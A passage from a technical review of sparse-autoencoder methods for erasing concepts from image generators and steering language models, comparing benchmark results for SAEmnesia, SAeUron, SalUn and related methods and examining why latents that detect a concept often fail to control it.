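| UCE | Yes | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% | 56.11% |

SAEmnesia beats SAeUron on all three scores. It also removes the target more often than SalUn, but SalUn does less damage to everything else and has a higher average. UCE removes objects about as reliably as SAEmnesia, but its average is lower than that of an unmodified generator.

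SalUn's advantage is limited to objects. On styles, SAEmnesia averages 98.19% and SalUn about 90.6%. Training on labels hardly matters for styles, because SAeUron, which trains its autoencoder without them, already averages 98.10%. The SAE methods also use less memory (2.8 GB, against 30.8 GB for SalUn) and less storage (0.2 GB, against 4 GB).

The measured benefit of labels for removing objects depends on which SAeUron result is the baseline. Cywiński and Deja reported an average of 83.69%, and Cassano and colleagues got 82.29% with the released code. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists SAeUron scores that average 89.96%. SAEmnesia leads the 82.29% result by 9.2 points, but the 89.96% average by only 1.6.

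The benchmark also has a serious flaw, because it counts a ruined picture as a successful removal if the classifier can't find the target in it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of SAEmnesia's six authors, used a vision-language model to look for visual artefacts such as grey blobs. The model found them in 49.8% of SAEmnesia's pictures and 57% of SAeUron's, but in only 2% of pictures made without erasure. On a smaller set of SAEmnesia's pictures, people found artefacts in 90.7%, while the model flagged 39.5%.

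The example pictures in the SAEmnesia paper look much cleaner, but they were made with gentler settings than the benchmark results. For those pictures, the team used a multiplier of −1 and applied the SAE only in the last 25 denoising steps to reduce artefacts.

### Why one latent per concept needs fewer trials

SAeUron has two settings to tune for each object, the number of top-scoring latents to change and the multiplier. Cassano and colleagues count 30 options for the first and 7 for the second, or 210 combinations, and each trial requires generating and scoring a batch of pictures. SAEmnesia always changes one latent, so it needs only 7 trials per object to tune the multiplier. For all 20 objects, the total falls from 4,200 trials to 140.

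The saving may be smaller in practice. SAeUron ended up using an average of 1.9 latents per object, so a search over one to five latents (35 combinations) might have found most of the same settings. Supervised training also takes about five times as long per step, although it happens only once.

SAEmnesia's advantage is more convincing for nudity, a broader concept than any of the benchmark's objects. A detector found 743 exposed body parts in 4,703 pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron reduced this to 18 by changing 205 latents. SAEmnesia reduced it to 47 with one latent and to 9 with two. SAEmnesia's SAE was trained on two nudity prompts, one for men and one for women, which may be why a single latent wasn't enough.

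### Removing nine objects in sequence

A company would probably want to remove many things from its generator. Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects one after another, keeping the earlier removals active. The objects were bears, cats, flowers, frogs, jellyfish, sea, statues, sandwiches and waterfalls. In the table, retention is the average of the two survival scores, and the single-object figures are averages over all 20 objects.

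| | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Targets gone, one object removed | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Targets gone, nine objects removed | 64.0% | 92.4% |
| Retention, one object removed | 79.9% | 89.9% |
| Retention, nine objects removed | 48.4% | 60.9% |

With nine concepts to remove, SAEmnesia still removes nearly all of them, while SAeUron misses more than a third. This is the clearest benefit of the labels, but they do much less to limit damage to everything else. From one removal to nine, retention falls by 29 points for SAEmnesia and 31 for SAeUron.

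A retention of 60.9% means about four in ten checks on the remaining objects and styles fail. The generator is too damaged to be useful after removing only nine objects. If each removal kept the same proportion of what was left, 20 removals would reduce retention to about a third.

The erasure rule helps explain why the damage accumulates. Each removal also changes some patches that don't contain its target, like the patch of grass in the flower example. With nine latents to edit, a given patch is more likely to exceed at least one threshold and be altered.

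### Similar concepts, new concepts and long lists

Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects, such as cats and dogs, still interfere with each other, because their decorrelation loss doesn't cover pairs of objects. They suggest adding stronger penalties for pairs of concepts with high CLIP similarity.

Kim and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of removal. The generator had to stop drawing dogs in a cartoon style, for example, but still draw dogs in other styles and other objects as cartoons. They adapted SAEmnesia to this task, which it was not designed for. It removed 81% of the targets but scored only 11% on keeping the same object in other styles.

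Their own method, SAEParate, scored 94% and 92% on these two measures. It uses a contrastive loss to make the patterns of active latents similar for examples of the same concept and different for examples of different concepts, rather than assigning each concept to one latent. For ordinary object removal, SAEParate averaged 95.1%, slightly above SalUn, and the sets of latents it changed for different objects no longer overlapped. Giving concepts distinct patterns of latents therefore seems to matter more than assigning each one a single latent.

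SAEmnesia also has a closed vocabulary. To erase a concept that was not in its training labels, a user can train a new SAE or take a shortcut, which is to generate some pictures of the concept, find the latent with the highest score for it, and edit that latent. Cassano and colleagues tested the shortcut by training on half of the styles and erasing the others. It removed the unseen styles 53% of the time, compared with nearly 97% for styles with labels. SAeUron removed them 51% of the time, so labels for some concepts give little help with others.

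The main experiments assign only 70 concepts to latents, the 20 objects and 50 styles. Cassano and colleagues expect difficulties with a list of 20,000 or more. Their SAE has 20,480 latents, so a list that long would leave almost none for the rest of the image. A larger SAE would have room, but it would still have to distinguish thousands of similar concepts.

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x, which is old by 2026 standards. In a preliminary test on SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia removed the target 64% of the time but kept other objects only 45% of the time. The average of these two scores is 54%, barely above the 50% that an unmodified generator would get. The test may understate SAEmnesia's performance, because the test's classifiers were trained on the benchmark's images rather than SDXL Turbo's.

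### Suppressing a concept and deleting the knowledge

Erasure with an SAE suppresses a concept without deleting what the generator learned about it. Cassano and colleagues point out that detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can therefore undo a mistaken removal or apply different removals for different customers. But anyone who can download the weights can run the generator without the SAE. Adversarial prompts also make removal less effective.

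Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, transfer the removal to the weights. They train an SAE without labels and find latents that are active for prompts with the target but not for matching prompts without it. They then fine-tune a copy of the generator with the loss

L = L(erase) + 0.02 × L(preserve)

L(erase) is the average squared value of the target latents. L(preserve) is the average squared difference between the other latents and their values in the original generator. After training, the generator runs without the SAE. When Jiang and colleagues erased the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of Snoopy prompts that gave a recognisable Snoopy fell from 95% to zero, while accuracy on other concepts stayed at about 95%. Van Gogh's style was harder to remove and remained recognisable in 14% of the pictures.

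Users can't undo this by detaching a module, but it may not delete the concept from the generator. The loss only measures latents at one layer, so the generator could keep information about Snoopy in a form that these latents don't detect. The same doubt applies to SalUn. A classifier can show that a generator no longer draws something when asked, but it can't show that the generator has lost the underlying knowledge.

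### Erasure in video and across the whole network

SAEmnesia attaches its SAE to a single block of an image generator. Two later methods extend erasure beyond this setting. One of them, *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), removes concepts from videos made by diffusion transformers. Its SAE has one part for the scene and another with a separate group of latents for each target. The generator's attention to the words of the prompt shows roughly where the target is, which provides labels without human annotators.

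Wang and colleagues' training loss penalises a target's latents whenever they are active outside that region or in examples of other concepts, a penalty SAEmnesia lacks. Wang and colleagues also limit each removal to the places and denoising steps where the target's latents are active. They report a 34.5% improvement in erasure accuracy over the strongest competing method.

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, October 2026) covers more of the network with a single SAE, trained without labels on four U-Net blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL. A small adapter for each block and a correction for each step adjust for differences in the activations. To erase a concept, Lei and Yao compare prompts with and without it to find ten latents per block, then subtract those latents' directions from the block's output.

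This worked very well for nudity. Of 139 pictures in which a detector had found exposed body parts, only one still triggered it after erasure, because of a visible foot. On a set of 142 prompts used in earlier work, the detector flagged 59 pictures without erasure, 16 with the best competing method and 1 with SharedSAE. These counts don't measure how much erasure changed the rest of each picture.

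Styles were much harder to remove. Lei and Yao tried to remove five, including watercolour and cyberpunk, but only weakened them, even with 50 latents per block. Styles are easier to remove than objects on UnlearnCanvas, but the benchmark's consistent, redrawn styles may make the task look easier than it is. A cyberpunk picture has neon colours, reflections and dramatic lighting throughout the scene, and no small set of latents seems to cover them all.

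Lei and Yao also found a likely cause of interference between similar objects. One latent was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and was active along the animal's body in each case. Suppressing it to remove horses could therefore affect cats and dogs too.

Sometimes the generator replaced the target with something else. When Lei and Yao suppressed a horse or a motorcycle, a person could appear in its place, often with a similar outline, because the early denoising steps had already fixed the layout. When they removed a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green spread into the background.

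## Why a feature that detects a concept may not control it

To erase a concept with an SAE, researchers look for latents that are active when the concept is present, then change those latents to try to remove it. This works only if the latents both detect and control the concept. A latent detects a concept if its value is high when the concept is present and low otherwise, and controls it if changing that value changes the output to match. The losses that tie a latent to its label in AlignSAE, SAEmnesia and the Guided SAE all reward detection, so something other than these losses has to make the latent control the concept.

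### What the encoder and the decoder each contribute

For latent i, let eᵢ be its row of the encoder matrix, bᵢ its offset and dᵢ its decoder direction. Its value for an activation x is

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

A common way to steer with the latent is to add a multiple of its direction:

x′ = x + a dᵢ

Detection depends on the encoder weights eᵢ, which appear only in the first formula. Control depends on the decoder direction dᵢ, which appears only in the second, and on how the later layers respond to that direction. Training for reconstruction links detection and control only loosely.

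Suppose a picture has the activation (s + n, n), where s is 1 for a smile and 0 for a serious face, and n is the picture's brightness. The weights (1, −1) detect smiles perfectly, since (s + n) − n = s. At brightness 2, a serious face has the activation (2, 2) and a smiling face has (3, 2), so an edit should add (1, 0). Adding the detector's weights instead gives (3, 1), which represents a darker picture with twice the normal smile. The second weight cancels out brightness in detection, but it causes both errors in the edit.

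A linear probe has only one set of weights, so steering with it risks this mistake. An SAE has a separate decoder direction, which Jørgensen and Hansen expect to represent the concept more cleanly than the encoder weights do. The SSAE avoids the problem because its regression predicts embeddings from labels, whereas a probe predicts labels from activations. In this example, the difference between its "smiling" and "serious" vectors would be (1, 0) if brightness did not vary with smiling.

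A decoder direction may also contribute almost nothing if the free latents already reconstruct the smile. Even an accurate direction may have little effect if later layers get the same information elsewhere, as GPT-2's later layers seem to do on two-step questions.

### How often the two properties occur together

Kulkarni and colleagues scored the interpretability and steerability of all 65,536 latents in the ordinary SAE from which they built the CB-SAE. The interpretability score measures how well a latent's activity fits its CLIP-Dissect name, and the steerability score measures how close LLaVA's one-word answer is to that name. They divided the latents into those above and below the average on each score.

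| | Below-average steering | Above-average steering |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

If interpretability and steering were unrelated, about 17% of the latents would be above average on both, so the observed 18.84% is only slightly more than chance. Of the latents that were easy to interpret, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the others. Interpretability is therefore a poor guide to whether a latent will steer well.

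Even this weak link may be partly artificial, because both scores depend on the same name. If no concept on the list describes a latent well, its name will fit its activity poorly and LLaVA's answer is unlikely to match the name. Kulkarni and colleagues found that 25.03% of latents steered well but were hard to interpret, and they describe these as abstract or composite features. But to score well on steering, these latents must have made LLaVA give answers close to their names, so the names seem to describe the latents' effects better than they describe when the latents are active.

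The labelled slots that Kulkarni and colleagues added show a similar gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. These steering scores come from the test that sets all other latents to zero.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, all latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Labelled slots | 0.323 | 0.231 |

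The labelled slots were more interpretable than the retained latents but steered less well. This comparison is slightly biased against the slots, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the retained latents partly for their high steering scores and did not select the slots this way. Compared with the original SAE, which is a fairer baseline, the slots had more than twice the average interpretability but only about 17% more steerability.

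This makes sense, since training the slots didn't involve LLaVA. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that when they used either score alone to choose which latents to delete, the other score fell.

### Removing one loss at a time from AlignSAE

The clearest evidence comes from AlignSAE, because Yang and colleagues retrained it without each of its three added losses and measured detection and control separately. They tested each version at its best steering strength. The table shows detection as slot accuracy on unseen wordings and control as the success rate of swaps.

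| Version | Correct slot | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.912 | 84.7% | 2 |
| No slot loss | 0.167 | 5.3% | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation | 0.689 | 4.6% | 10 |
| No answer prediction | 0.172 | 72.0% | 100 |

Without the decorrelation loss, the slots still identified the relation in 69% of cases, about four times as often as guessing would, but hardly any swaps worked. Yang and colleagues attribute the failed swaps to the relation leaking into the free latents, which the loss is meant to prevent.

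Removing answer prediction had the opposite effect. Slot accuracy fell almost to the 0.167 expected from guessing, yet 72% of swaps succeeded. A swap adds a slot's decoder direction without using the encoder, so it can work even if the encoder activates the wrong slot. The slot loss was still in place, so it is unclear why accuracy fell so far. The strength of 100 is also hard to interpret because it multiplies the decoder direction. If this version had much shorter directions, the actual edits may have been no larger than usual.

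### Steering strength and failed swaps

A slot's control also depends on how strongly it is activated. With all the losses, 54% of swaps succeeded at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and only 23% at strength 10. The original activation still contains the relation in the question, and at strength 1 the added direction often fails to override it. At strength 10 the direction probably overwhelms other information GPT-2 needs, such as who the question is about.

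The failed swaps support this explanation. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-2 where Jesse Kian Tate went to college and activated the "major" slot at strength 10. The model answered "Geography", which is a major, but Tate's major in the invented biography is Physical Therapy.

At strength 10, 83% of the failures had the right type of answer but the wrong entity. Counting successful swaps as well, the type was right in 87% of all swaps, compared with 96% at strength 2. The stronger edit therefore still largely controlled what type of answer GPT-2 gave, but it produced exactly the right fact far less often.

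The outputs of failed swaps varied between relations. At strength 10, every failed swap to "birth date" still produced a date, but 40% of failed swaps to "major" produced something other than an academic subject.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

The same gap appears in larger language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering at two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

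| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but was the worst of these at steering. Steering with the difference between the average activations with and without a concept worked better. This fits the smile example, where subtracting the averages cancels out brightness if it doesn't vary with smiling.

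Comparing the two SAE rows tests even more directly whether better detection improves control. Choosing the latent that best separated labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it. The direction is trained to be active on text that contains the concept and to make the model more likely to write responses that contain it. ReFT-r1 steered far better than the SAE latents, though less well than prompting. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering together may be the key to further progress.

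They also tested 14 steering strengths and found that responses always followed the instruction less well as strength increased. In earlier layers, increasing the strength beyond a certain point also made the concept appear less often, much like the decline in AlignSAE's swaps at strength 10.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If detection is a poor guide, researchers can test a latent's effect directly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most favours. The latent's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly which are also on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the most highly ranked token on the list. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary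 of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is the increase in P caused by strengthening the latent.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Setting it very high made the model repeat "school", as if the model had just read "primary" and was predicting the word that often comes next. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81, and it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

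In a sample of 100 latents from every layer, few latents scored high on both measures. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Latents in between scored low on both.

Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. In the larger model, this filter raised the SAE's steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 21%). Prompting scored about 1.07. They report a larger, two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the figures from Wu and colleagues instead of their own unfiltered runs.

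The filter also makes the test easier, because each concept has one latent and removing that latent removes the concept from the average. This does not help a user who wants one of the removed concepts.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared whole SAEs instead of single latents. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering. The link was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and disappeared in those with hundreds.

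They also proposed choosing latents by how much strengthening each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. For the smallest of the three models, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they used Arad and colleagues' output score.

Wang and colleagues report that after this selection, interpretability no longer predicted steering. However, they compared interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. An SAE that starts from a low score can improve by a large percentage and still steer badly, so this finding doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the best latents steer.

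### When good labels are enough

However, in work published in May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to Stack Exchange tags and found that they steered far better than those of Wu and colleagues, though still less well than prompting. They also required these latents to reach a minimum output score, but dropping that requirement reduced performance only modestly. Latents chosen only because they were active on the right posts also controlled the topic, which surprised the two researchers.

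In one example, a model with its "alcohol" latent strengthened was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir", then added a warning about excessive drinking.

The results probably differ partly because the studies chose their concepts differently. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, and most of the tags were simple topics such as baseball. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of latents, which often concern individual words and can be inaccurate. Detection may be a reasonable guide to control when a latent matches a broad topic very closely, but a poor one otherwise. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not get the method to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

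Negation is a harder case. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) ranks latents in three language models by how much more active they are on negative sentences than on affirmative ones. Steering with the top ten together worked only at a few layers of each model, and even there, only a small fraction of the top latents strongly controlled negation on their own. A simpler steering vector worked at most early and middle layers, so the models' handling of negation could be steered at those layers.

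*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports, across several tasks and steering methods, that the latents with the highest activation statistics are not the best to steer with. It proposes adding other latents whose directions resemble that of a linear probe. This suggests that feature splitting is part of the problem, because the highest-scoring latent may represent only part of the concept.

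The output score rewards latents that directly promote particular words, so it favours late layers. AlignSAE's slots worked best in the middle of GPT-2, where the "major" direction led later layers to look up the word "Dance" rather than promoting it directly. A latent like this could have a low output score and still give good control.

### Labels that describe only when a latent is active

A latent can strongly affect the output without doing what its label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in the Gemma 2 2B language model that was most active when the model described itself as an AI and compared itself with humans. They varied the latent's strength while asking the model open-ended questions, such as which topics it found fascinating.

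Without steering, 97% of the answers contained a disclaimer about being an AI, and 6% used a collective "we". Subtracting the latent's direction at a strength of 200 reduced the share with disclaimers to 61%, and all the answers used "we". Most of these steered answers were as coherent as normal text. One would expect fewer disclaimers from the latent's label, but not the switch to "we".

A similar latent in a Qwen model had an effect more directly opposed to its label. Strengthening it reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 88% to 34% and produced a contemplative, philosophical voice instead. This example is weaker because only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of the steered answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the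 50 top-ranked Qwen latents for similar switches and found no other coherent case. They explain that Qwen's text is already breaking down at the strengths that change its voice, so the result doesn't show that such switches are rare.

Testing latents one at a time can also hide their effects. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents associated with philosophical language left recipes and car instructions intact, apparently because the other two compensated. When all three were suppressed together, 7 of 72 answers had the structure of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of the details. Random directions that distorted the activation by about the same amount did this in 6 of 2,400 answers.

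### Which of these results should apply to image generators

The argument about encoders and decoders applies to any SAE, and image-generation experiments provide some direct evidence of the gap between detection and control. In the CB-AE experiments on generated faces, adapting CLIP with 128 labelled pictures improved the module's concept accuracy by about 9 points but its interventions by only 1 point. CASL's edits became less precise as He and colleagues added latents that improved detection.

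Xu and colleagues ran the closest test inside image generators. They chose features only by what each one detects, comparing a text request with the image patches that activate each feature most. On average, the chosen features moved the target region towards the request in every SAE and generator tested. This is encouraging, although the averages use the best of several strengths for each picture.

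Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before the search improved the average gain by 40% on SANA-Sprint, 44% on SANA and 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Changes outside the target region increased for all 15 SAEs with SANA but decreased for 14 of the 15 with Nitro. Xu and colleagues suggest that these side effects were inconsistent because they choose features by what activates them, whereas the side effects depend on what the decoder directions add.

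They also compared feature edits with images generated from a rewritten prompt and the same starting noise. The table shows the best feature-editing result for each generator. Gain is the increase in similarity between the target region and the request, multiplied by 1,000. Outside change is the LPIPS difference in the rest of the picture.

| Generator | Gain, prompt | Gain, one feature | Outside change, prompt | Outside change, one feature |
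|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 | 33.4 | 0.393 | 0.166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 | 22.6 | 0.290 | 0.054 |
| SANA | 39.3 | 30.0 | 0.421 | 0.242 |

Prompting produced the requested change more strongly than feature edits did, as it did in language models, but it also changed much more of the rest of the picture. Feature edits preserved more of the picture partly because a mask confined them to the target object, while the rewritten prompt had no such limit. These SAEs were trained without labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether supervised features would do better.

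Other results are harder to transfer to diffusion models. Arad and colleagues' scores depend on the tokens that a language model reads and predicts, and a denoiser has no equivalent vocabulary. The finding that early layers detect concepts and late layers control them may not apply either. An edit's effect in a diffusion model depends on both the denoising step and the block, so researchers would have to test a latent at each combination.

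The role of decorrelation is also untested in image generators. SAEmnesia has no loss that separates its labelled latents from the free ones, and removing such a loss from AlignSAE almost eliminated successful swaps. Yet SAEmnesia removes its targets about 95% of the time, perhaps because its strongly negative edits outweigh any copies of the concept left in the free latents. Edits that strong may also contribute to the damage in its pictures. Training SAEmnesia with and without such a loss, then comparing how strong an edit each version needs, would show whether decorrelation matters there too.

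An image edit could also produce the right type of thing but the wrong instance of it. For example, it could turn a cat into a dog, but not in the breed or pose the user asked for, and a classifier that recognises only "dog" would count it as a success. Similarly, when Lei and Yao suppressed a horse, a person appeared in its place. One could predict from the latents' labels that the horse would disappear, but not what would replace it.

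Selecting latents by their effect is less useful for a supervised SAE than for an ordinary one. An ordinary SAE has thousands of latents, so a user can discard one that steers badly and try another. A supervised SAE usually has one slot per concept. Testing all the slots takes little compute, but if the "blond hair" slot fails to change hair colour, there may be no good substitute. The remedy would be to train the slot's decoder direction on the pictures it produces, as the CB-AE does.
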